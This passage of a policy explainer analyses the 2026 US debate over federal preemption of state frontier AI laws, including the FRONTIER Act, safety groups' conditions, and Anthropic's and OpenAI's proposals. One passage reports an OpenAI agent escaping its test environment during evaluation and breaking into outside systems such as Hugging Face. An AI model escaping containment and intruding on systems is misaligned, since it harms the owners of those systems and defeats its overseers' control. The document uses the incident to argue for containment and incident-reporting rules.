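Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI (the release calls it Secure AI Now) also did not go as far as accepting preemption. He called the bill imperfect but the strongest federal frontier bill so far. A few days later, in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) urged Congress not to let a dispute over preemption block the rest of the legislation. He rejected the usual argument for a federal ceiling and said legislators should judge a framework by whether it improves oversight, without trying to settle every question of state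 authority in the same bill. This suggests he would rather pass the federal duties and leave preemption for later, an option the bill's sponsors had not offered.

Daniel Parshall, founder of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, praised the sponsors' speed in a quote for their release. His full article, *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), is also favourable but asks for fixes to the preemption clause and the federal duties. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill because it would create a market for verifiers. The sponsors' concessions also won over at least one organisation outside the safety community, the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed GAAIA's preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases.

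### The case for trading at all

King's main reason for preemption is that state laws could duplicate or contradict one another, which might force a company to build separate products for different states or stop operating in some of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, because the industry is national and the federal government is building unique expertise in it. A federal statute would also reach every developer in the country, whereas New York's act applies only where there is some connection to New York.

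Knapp replies that the states are converging. California's law influenced New York's and Illinois's, and he expects the three laws to set a de facto national standard long before fifty states produce a patchwork. The laws support his view so far, since a developer that meets New York's deadlines for reporting incidents also meets the other two states'. Every company that offers a frontier model nationwide already has to deal with these laws. Uniformity would save companies some paperwork and protect them from future state laws, but by itself it would give safety advocates little they lack now.

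Federal capacity is a better reason to accept a deal. Bullock argues that AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the country may need demanding regulation, and only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional position to carry it out. Agencies cannot build that expertise in a few months, so they should start before they need it. He concedes that the Commerce Department may not prioritize the work at first, but thinks having the legal powers in place would still help if the government's attitude changed.

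Bullock also points to a recent case in which the government had no set procedure to follow. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He takes no position on whether they were right about the danger. The FRONTIER Act would create a procedure for such cases. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days provisionally and 90 days by final order, and the developer could demand a quick hearing.

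But the bill may not build the capacity Bullock wants. Parshall points out that it appropriates no money. The Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the office would have no power to subpoena documents after an incident. GAAIA had at least authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

Congress could create a well-funded federal agency and still leave SB 53 in place. Safety advocates who accept preemption do so to win votes for the bill. Obernolte wanted preemption from the start, and any bill passed in the ordinary way needs support from both parties to get through the Senate. The case for federal capacity therefore justifies a trade only if Congress would refuse to create the same agency without preemption.

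Leicht's warning that a later Congress may offer less is a third reason to accept. Bullock also starts from the difficulty of passing federal laws but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, and their first frontier laws were meant as a foundation for stronger ones. If Congress overrides those laws and then fails to update its own, rules that were good enough for the models of 2026 could remain in force for far more dangerous ones. He objected to GAAIA for this reason, even though its preemption would have expired after three years, because he feared that Congress would lock in the framework indefinitely. The two arguments conflict less when the preemption clause is narrow, since states can then respond to new dangers in other ways while Congress does nothing.

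### What would supporters want changed?

Supporters and critics disagreed about what counts as narrow scope. Bullock expected courts to apply GAAIA's clause to any state law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop AI. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. On that reading, a state chatbot law could be preempted if companies had to retrain their models to comply.

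Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter reply to Bullock, objects that he kept writing "AI development" where the draft had "model" development. Far more companies build products on top of models than train them, and those product companies can meet most state rules without changing the model, through measures such as filters, age checks and instructions to the chatbot. The objection answers several of Bullock's examples well. Idaho's chatbot law, for instance, places its duties on whoever offers the service and expressly protects the model's developer from liability for an operator's violations. But the objection does not answer his larger worry about future state laws on model training itself, which GAAIA would have blocked on either reading.

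The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this dispute by listing three subjects in its preemption clause. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the clause as matching preemption to the functions that the federal law takes over, which is nearly Bullock's condition. But Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that loose drafting could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

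AVERI's condition, **no gap before the federal rules start**, may be the most urgent. Carson says the federal market for private assessors would take years to set up, while preemption would begin immediately. Suppose Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and preemption displaced the Illinois audits due to start in January 2028. If the federal system were not ready by then, nobody outside the companies would have a legal duty to check their safety plans. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement takes effect. Ball's draft would have left a similar but shorter gap, since preemption would have begun on enactment but developers would have had 180 days to publish their first safety plans.

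Parshall also warns that states might be unable to enforce their own transparency requirements even if a court struck down the federal ones, because nothing in the bill makes preemption depend on the federal duties surviving. He thinks adding one sentence to the bill would fix this, and it is hard to see why a sponsor who wanted a fair exchange would refuse.

A **sunset** would be a bigger concession for the companies. Ball's version would suit safety advocates best, because preemption would lapse while the federal duties continued. Companies that wanted to keep preemption would then have to return to Congress and offer something for it. GAAIA's sunset gave safety advocates less leverage, since it would have ended most of the federal rules too. Carson says that because the FRONTIER Act has no sunset, it would permanently constrain the states.

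Supporters of the bill most often praise its **audit** provisions. Bullock's condition is that federal officials set rules on auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, and the bill provides for such rules most fully for IVOs. AVERI asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, but its comment didn't say which ones.

Parshall and Carson also want federal **protection for whistleblowers**, which the sponsors dropped when they cut GAAIA down. Parshall notes that an employee could report a danger through the bill's confidential channel and then lose their job for it. The omission matters less in California and Illinois, whose own protections would probably survive. Parshall regarded GAAIA's version as its best-designed provision, but Bullock saw little value in it, so restoring the old text would satisfy Parshall but not Bullock.

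**State enforcement** received far less attention in these responses. Ball's draft relies on the Federal Trade Commission for enforcement, while the FRONTIER Act gives state attorneys general a secondary role. That role matters most if federal officials are reluctant to act, because a state could then enforce the national standard even after losing its own standard.

The table compares these conditions with the bill as introduced in July 2026. It includes conditions that people attached to earlier proposals. It also includes ARI's criticisms, which are not a promise of support if Congress addresses them.

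| Condition | Who has asked for it | Does the FRONTIER Act as introduced meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption covers only what the federal law regulates | Bullock; ARI wants tighter drafting | Mostly, though the incident-reporting clause reaches beyond catastrophic risk |
| State frontier laws are exempt | Mowshowitz, about the White House framework | No |
| State laws stay in force until federal replacements are ready | AVERI; ARI objects to the gap | No |
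| Preemption ends if courts strike down the federal duties | Parshall | No |
| Outside audits under federal rules on auditors' independence | Bullock; AVERI wants clearer provisions | Largely: yearly audits for large developers and licensed IVOs for very large ones, but no licence for the yearly auditors |
| Preemption expires | Ball, after three years; Bullock suggested two; ARI objects to the lack of a sunset | No |
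| States can enforce the federal duties | No supporter discussed here made it a stated condition | Partly: state attorneys general can sue, but federal cases take priority |
| Federal whistleblower protection | Parshall and ARI; Bullock wanted a stronger version in GAAIA | No, though state protections would probably survive |
| Officials can lower the computing threshold | King and Parshall | No, they can only raise it |

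## Which AI safety groups reject preemption, and what would change their minds?

Safety groups that oppose preemption rarely reject it in every form. Most of them name a price, though they differ on what Congress would have to pay. Their refusals in 2026 fall into three kinds:

- **No preemption at all.** Congress may regulate AI but should leave every state law in place.
- **No preemption without substantive rules.** Congress may displace state laws only if it also controls how safe models must be, instead of just making developers publish what they do.
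- **No ceiling.** Congress may set a national minimum as long as states can go beyond it.

The clearest examples of absolute refusal come from outside the safety community. In May, before the sponsors had published a draft, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said Representative Trahan should "immediately abandon any consideration of federal preemption". The Tech Oversight Project (2026) warned her that helping to limit the states' powers would "irrevocably mar" her record on digital safety.

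Weissman was speaking in support of a petition to Trahan that Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also backed. In *Voters Warn Trahan*, Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, said that freezing state efforts would leave children, families and workers more vulnerable, and urged Trahan to "oppose this preemption legislation". He was opposing one bill, which leaves open whether Encode would accept a different preemption clause.

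The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from AI, set a condition for preemption in March, when its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, responded to the White House framework. He said that any framework with "federal preemption without meaningful guardrails" was not serious about protecting Americans (Jones 2026, in *Statement*). He did not define meaningful guardrails, and the outline he was responding to offered almost none, so it is unclear from his response whether the audits and emergency powers in later bills would be enough.

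The Alliance for Secure AI made a similar demand in June, when the Great American AI Act (GAAIA) appeared. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought GAAIA failed to do this because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. But he praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. Ten days later the Washington Examiner quoted him supporting the draft's independent assessors and saying that states "should continue to lead on AI protections".

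The Alliance then signed a harsher letter, in which more than 130 organisations, most of them from outside the safety community, asked congressional leaders on June 18 to reject GAAIA, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The letter, which Check My Ads published as *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, calls the state ban the heart of the proposal and the rest "wrapping". The signatories ask Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it", which rules out a federal ceiling. But a few lines later they say Congress should not take state laws away until it offers far stronger protections in each area, which implies that a ceiling might be acceptable if the federal rules were strong enough.

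### ARI's campaign against GAAIA

ARI did more than any other safety group to turn opposition into a public campaign. It works on child safety and civil rights as well as frontier risk, and it used those subjects to reach voters. On June 1, three days before the draft came out, it began advertising in Trahan's Massachusetts district. The petition had passed 4,000 signatures by then, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*.

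MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes the two advertisements, which had a six-figure budget. One cuts from footage of 1960s civil rights demonstrations to claims that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan is on their side. The other plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots linked to a suicide and a school shooting, and asks viewers to call Trahan.

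Both advertisements exaggerate what GAAIA would have done. The draft kept civil rights laws of general applicability and many rules on how companies offer chatbots. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, conceded as much in a *Boston Globe* op-ed. As the column describes them, neither advertisement mentions the state frontier laws, which GAAIA would most clearly have displaced. Leicht had argued the year before that voters care more about jobs and children than about catastrophic risk, and ARI's choice of subjects fits his view.

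Carson made a stronger case in the statement MacKenzie published as *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* when the draft was released. He called the draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state legislation into a federal ceiling. He argued that states should remain free to act because they had regulated technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

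Trahan replied that the draft made the toughest state laws the national framework. She and Carson could both be right. GAAIA's assessors went beyond anything the states required, so the federal rules would have been stricter in that respect at first. Carson was worried about the following three years, when a state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models could not have passed a law against it.

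The June 18 letter gives the best argument for thinking that GAAIA endangered the laws in ARI's advertisements too:

1. Companies prevent dangerous behaviour mainly by training a model not to engage in it. The signatories cite developers' own safety frameworks, which they say treat filters added afterwards as a thin last defence.
2. A state rule about what a model may do can therefore look like a rule about how to develop it.
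3. Developers would make that argument in court against nearly any state AI law.
4. A state attorney general with a small budget might give up before a judge ruled, even if the state would have won.

The signatories point to California's AB 1064, a bill to restrict chatbots that pose certain risks to children. The bill was written as a limit on deployment, but critics said it would force companies to change how they train and evaluate their models. The first step of the argument is overstated, since companies can often comply with such a rule by using age checks and filters. But the fourth step requires only a plausible defence and a long lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause weakens the argument considerably.

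The MASSterList column accused ARI of attacking an ally for little gain, since Trahan faced only token opposition for re-election. Carson had helped develop the kind of transparency rules she was proposing, and he wrote that she was right to seek federal standards. In February, he and Steinhauser had endorsed a Senate bill on AI standards and research in comments released by the Office of Sen. Todd Young (2026). They disagreed with Trahan over what states should give up in exchange for a federal law.

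### What would count as a substantive rule?

A disclosure law such as SB 53 can leave a dangerous decision entirely to the company. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model would help an amateur make a pathogen. If the developer's safety plan allows release whenever managers judge that the benefits outweigh the risks, it can release the model without breaking the law.

The June letter objected to GAAIA on this ground. It called GAAIA's audits and enforcement provisions legitimate proposals but said the draft "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe". Carson made the same objection to the FRONTIER Act in July. ARI objected that the bill leaves developers to weigh the risks and benefits of a high-risk model and decide for themselves whether to release it, although they have a strong incentive to do so. This objection is fair but incomplete, because an independent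 verification organization (IVO) would also assess that balance for very large developers, though it could not veto a release.

People who prefer disclosure, as Ball does, can reasonably answer that regulators do not yet have a reliable measure of how much risk a safeguard removes, and that publishing plans and incidents would help them develop one. The lack of a measure is a bigger problem for a rule that sets a technical pass mark than for one that lets officials stop a particular model after seeing evidence about it.

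The table compares the bill as introduced in July with four kinds of rules that go beyond disclosure. Its entries draw on the bill's text and a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

| Rule | What it would do | Is it in the FRONTIER Act as introduced? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Outsiders test each frontier model before the public can use it | Partly. Developers report on their own risk assessments, and IVOs assess very large developers, but no outsider has to clear a model |
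| Power to halt a model | Officials can stop its development, release or internal use | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk, under temporary orders |
| Licensing | A developer needs official permission to train or release a model | No. Only IVOs need licences |
| Liability | A developer pays for the harm its model causes | No new right to sue. General liability law remains, but IVOs are shielded from most suits over a catastrophe |

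**Testing before release** was already the subject of another bill in Congress. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21, two days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Warner's bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Leicht had also asked for some testing of this kind in 2025, so opponents of a deal are not the only ones who want it.

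The **power to halt a model** is the closest the FRONTIER Act comes to what these groups want, and ARI gave the sponsors credit for it. But the Act puts the burden of proof on the government, while licensing would put it on the developer. Under licensing, the developer in the pathogen example could not release its model until it had satisfied an official. Under the Act, it could release the model unless the Commerce Secretary intervened. To do so, the Secretary would first have to determine that the danger was present or impending, and the company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing and could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

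The emergency section would also become the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but it could leave the government with no other option if the Secretary were unwilling to act.

An incident in July shows the limits of rules that apply only at release. During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent using two of the company's models, one an unreleased prototype, escaped its test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. A release licence would not have prevented the break-in, because the prototype had not been released. With incident reporting, officials would have learned of it only afterwards. Preventing it would have taken a rule on how companies contain models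 during testing. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety plans might eventually include such a rule, but the bill does not specify one.

Some of the campaign's language about **liability** was misleading. ARI named its petition site NoBigTechImmunity.com, and its spokesman Chris MacKenzie said that freezing state laws would give the industry "immunity from accountability". Neither GAAIA nor the FRONTIER Act gives developers general immunity from lawsuits, and both preserve generally applicable state law. A narrower risk is that a developer sued after a disaster could argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that the claim conflicts with a federal safety scheme. A group worried about liability could ask Congress to rule out that defence explicitly.

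### Did the narrower July bill change their positions?

The FRONTIER Act changed the tone of most of these groups. Encode and ARI make the best comparison because both had backed the May petition. In mid-June, MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* still listed Encode in the coalition gathering signatures against GAAIA's preemption clause. After the FRONTIER Act appeared, Encode's general counsel called it a step in the right direction, while ARI said it needed critical changes.

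The gap between Encode and ARI is smaller than it looks, since neither accepted the preemption clause. Encode's comment appeared in a collection of praise that Trahan's office compiled, while ARI wrote its own press release. But Encode also said that important issues remained, and ARI's Carson said he was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns.

Encode had an obvious reason to soften its position, because Billen's objection in May was about children, families and workers, and the July bill expressly saves state laws that protect minors from AI systems. The bill still threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which Billen had helped to advance. Encode's July comment does not list its remaining objections, but they probably concern those two laws.

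ARI's objections became more specific between June and July. In its June advertising release, Carson said there were many ways to pass federal safeguards without sweeping away state protections. By July he was criticising the clause's immediate start, loose drafting and lack of an expiry date, all of which the sponsors could fix without abandoning preemption. ARI might then accept a narrow, temporary clause that took effect once the federal assessors were working, but it has not promised to. Resolving its complaint about who decides on release would require a larger change to the bill. ARI also has a growing stake in state legislation. It has announced a programme that covers all 50 states, adds a dozen staff and includes frontier risk among its subjects (Rocco, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*).

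The Alliance for Secure AI changed its public language the most. In June it signed a letter asking Congress to reject GAAIA, and in July its policy manager called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal frontier bill to date. Its view of preemption changed much less. In June it wanted federal audits and continued state leadership, and after the July bill it still did not argue for a federal ceiling on state rules.

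Individual experts also praised the bill without taking a position on the trade. Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville professor, called the bill a "positive step" because it recognised that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026).

Then, on November 19, Trahan's office published a summary under which the preemption clause would become a floor, though the sponsors had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On paper, this concedes what the June letter asked for. It would also make Carson's complaints about the start date and the missing sunset much weaker, because states could keep stronger audits. Developers would still make the first decision about releasing a dangerous model, but a group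 that wanted licensing could ask a state to enact it, so it would have much less reason to fight the federal bill.

### The supporters' reply

Trahan answered her critics in *Congress must act now on AI*, arguing that refusing has a downside too. She wrote that she could not tell people in Haverhill, a city in her district, that lawmakers "saw what was coming and decided to wait for a more opportune moment". If safety groups reject every bill that preempts any state law, Congress may pass nothing, and the country would have no licensed assessors and no federal procedure for stopping a dangerous model.

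The June signatories thought this was a false choice. They wrote that Congress could pass the good parts of GAAIA on their own merits "whenever it likes". Congress does have that power, but its record is discouraging. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills carrying most of the GAAIA package had cleared the House Science Committee in July and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Those bills did not include the disputed frontier provisions, so preemption cannot be the only thing holding up AI legislation. Obernolte was then hoping for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and perhaps a December floor vote on a combined package. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thought disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both supported them.

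Opponents can answer that refusing has won them concessions so far. Within seven weeks of their rejecting GAAIA, the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption clause, and in November the sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand. ARI's advertisements may have had little to do with these changes, since Bullock and others were pressing for a narrower clause on legal grounds at the same time. The next House will have a Democratic majority, which gives opponents another reason to wait, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

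If the talks failed, safety groups would also keep more than supporters of the trade sometimes imply, because all three state frontier laws would survive. But none of those laws lets officials halt a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act does, and that power goes further beyond disclosure than any other in the Act. Groups that say disclosure is not enough would therefore lose the most by refusing the trade.

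## What do the AI developers want from a federal law?

Anthropic and OpenAI both want Congress to impose safety rules on the largest AI developers, including themselves, and to override some state laws once those rules exist. They disagree about how strong the federal rules must be and how much state law Congress should override, and Anthropic's position seemed to change between June and October 2026.

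### Anthropic: a strict condition, then a weaker bill

Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an op-ed that he sympathised with worries about inconsistent state laws and competition with China, but that AI was moving too fast for such a long ban, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He proposed a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead. This standard could later replace narrow state disclosure rules, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic was therefore open to preemption from the start, but only in exchange for a federal standard. In a later statement, Amodei said he still preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but that Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 because it couldn't wait for Congress.

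When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Anthropic therefore gave up little by endorsing the bill.

On June 10, 2026, six days after GAAIA appeared, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic (2026) set out its terms in a document called the Advanced AI Framework:

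- Congress should override state law only if the federal law matches or exceeds the strongest measures in the framework.
- Preemption should cover only the specific functions that Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators.
- Courts should resolve ambiguity in the states' favour.
- Complying with federal rules should not protect a developer from liability under state law.

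GAAIA would have preempted nearly all state regulation of model development, which is broader than the "surgical" preemption that Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for. Anthropic also wanted the government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, which went beyond anything then before Congress.

Anthropic's framework would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, but only if they also earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months of enactment, each of these companies would need an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's risk report. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Anthropic left open how officials should stop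 a dangerous model, with options ranging from lawsuits to direct bans on releasing further models.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected favourable comments on the FRONTIER Act in July, and none came from an AI developer. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. The draft would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block the model, and no other agency could have halted a model on its own. The draft would also have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reports, which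 are roughly the three areas the FRONTIER Act covers.

Many safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The restriction on other agencies supports his claim, because it would probably have prevented the administration from using export controls as it did against Fable 5 in June.

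The draft also fell short of the condition Anthropic had set in June. The framework would have allowed preemption only in exchange for its strongest measures, including bans on new releases by developers that skipped a required evaluation. The draft offered preemption but limited the power to block models to cases of imminent catastrophe.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on October 18 that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing AI development were too new to put into legal language. He wrote that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and that Anthropic would revise the clause to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who found the reply inadequate, includes it in full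 in his thezvi post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, criticized the draft from the other side. He warned that its lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The June framework's revenue and spending tests would exclude nearly all start-ups, but the lower threshold would be a serious problem if computing power alone decided who was covered.

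### OpenAI: let the states converge, then replace their laws

In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the 781 state AI bills it had counted and offered voluntary data sharing in exchange, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. The proposal would have placed no new binding duties on developers.

By June 2026, OpenAI was offering more. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposes what it calls reverse federalism, in which states first pass similar frontier laws, Congress then adopts and extends those rules nationally, and Congress finally preempts state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI named the three state frontier laws as the foundation. In a policy agenda published the next day, OpenAI (2026) again supported all three laws and their eventual preemption.

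OpenAI's wording would displace more state law than Anthropic's June wording. If California banned the release of models without safeguards against biological weapons, the ban might survive the FRONTIER Act. Under OpenAI's wording, Congress would override the ban because it regulates one of the risks in OpenAI's federal framework. Under Anthropic's June wording, the ban would survive unless Congress had expressly taken over decisions about release.

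OpenAI also wanted CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, which understaffing could cause, the developer could release the model without the required evaluation and face no penalty. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the plan relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

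In July OpenAI was still wary of state regulation. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called GAAIA a productive step but warned of "policy creep" in state laws. He also wrote that states should not have to conduct highly technical reviews better left to federal experts.

OpenAI's position shifted after its agents broke into Hugging Face that month. In its June blueprint, OpenAI had asked companies to report critical incidents involving deployed models, which might not have included a break-in by an unreleased model during testing. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). Under its proposal, developers would have to promptly notify an outside organisation if a model got past its security during development or testing and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems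 or data.

On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to act before it adjourned and urged states to keep legislating until it did. He endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature:

- SB 813, a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks
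- AB 1405, registration and independence rules for AI auditors
- SB 1119, protections for children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, screening duties for companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it

SB 813 was the biggest change from July, because it gives a state a role in the technical assessments that OpenAI still prefers to leave to federal officials. Lehane did not mention preemption in the September post, and he wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". But he cited the June blueprint, which calls for preemption, as the company's plan for Congress.

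The table compares the main proposals.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | OpenAI's blueprint, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must Congress enact before overriding state law? | Rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | The duties in the draft | A comprehensive federal framework |
| Which state laws would go? | Those on the specific functions Congress takes over | Those on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reports | Those that regulate the same frontier risks |
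| Who would check the developer? | An independent evaluator who publishes a review | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom the developer could pay | A yearly compliance auditor, certified technical assessors and CAISI |
| Who could stop a model? | Left open, with options from court orders to direct agency action | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | CAISI could not; developers would decide on release |

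Google asked the White House in March 2025 for federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI. In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic had split from Google and OpenAI on safety legislation. It also reported that Anthropic had left a trade group to which both companies belong, because of a separate dispute over tracking and exporting AI chips. Advocates who negotiate with the industry are therefore dealing with companies that want different laws.

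### Why ask for both safety rules and uniformity?

A law requiring developers to test their models and publish safety plans would change little for a developer that already does both. It would mainly burden rivals that do less, such as xAI, whose safety plan is minimal.

Common rules can also reduce the pressure on developers to hurry. A company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to one that does not, but that risk is smaller if a law delays both. This would help explain why OpenAI, which has paused some of its own training, wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Lehane also gives the commercial reason that people will not adopt AI if they do not trust it.

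Uniform rules help companies most by protecting them from laws that states have not written yet. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adding different laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). A developer that expects stricter state laws therefore has a reason to accept federal duties now, even if no state would impose the same duties this year.

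Companies also gain from particular clauses:

- **Audits** let a careful developer show customers and officials that an outsider has checked its work. They would be worth more if passing one protected the company in court, but Anthropic's framework rejects that protection and OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket safe harbours.
- **Size thresholds** can help or hurt the largest companies. Fortune raised the possibility that OpenAI's request to California would create a regulatory moat, meaning costs that keep competitors out. High thresholds weaken that argument because they exempt small firms, but a growing challenger would have to start paying for audits just as it became a serious competitor.
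- **Limits on emergency powers** protect developers from arbitrary officials. Anthropic has an obvious interest in them after losing the use of Fable 5. Bullock thinks that someone who takes safety seriously might also want weaker powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly, according to thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act offer developers the same exchange. In a release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promises them "a single, clear national standard to build on" along with the new oversight.

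### The political money

Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund that Leicht had warned about, launched in August 2025. Its main early backers were Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are not evidence of OpenAI's position on a bill. The fund said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national AI law in place of state rules, and in November 2025 it announced a $10 million campaign for one. That month it also named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

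Meta set up its own political committees in 2025 to support state candidates who favour lighter AI regulation, and said it would spend tens of millions of dollars through them.

Public First is the main fund on the other side. ARI's president, Brad Carson, started it in late 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the network's advocacy arm. Anthropic said the group opposes preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. These figures are from early 2026 and do not cover the whole midterm campaign.

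Carson led ARI's campaign against GAAIA while also leading a fund that Anthropic had helped to finance. ARI and Public First are separate organisations, and an overlap in leadership does not show that Anthropic influences ARI. ARI and Anthropic also differ on at least one important point. ARI credited the FRONTIER Act's sponsors for the power to halt a model, which Anthropic's October draft would have made much weaker. Still, the two share a political ally, which is relevant when they make the same argument about preemption.

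### Does company support mean the price is too low?

Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called GAAIA a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The group's reasoning is that companies know better than anyone what a law will cost them, so if they welcome one, the preemption is probably worth more to them than the duties cost. But the industry was divided over GAAIA. The Washington Examiner reported opposition from groups that represent it, as well as from labour and civil society.

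Supporters of a deal see company backing as a sign that a law could pass, which is why Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure and audits could move quickly. California's history offers some evidence for this view. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but later signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The endorsement may not have been why he signed, though, because SB 53 also required less of developers.

Advocates disagreed sharply about Anthropic's draft. Bullock called it a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and gave the company some credit for proposing one. He liked its provisions on auditors' continuing work and access to information, but thought it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act on federal rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He thought new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act because the politics had moved towards safety since July. Mowshowitz thought the draft read like something opponents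 of regulation should be proposing, and was not sure it would make people safer than doing nothing.

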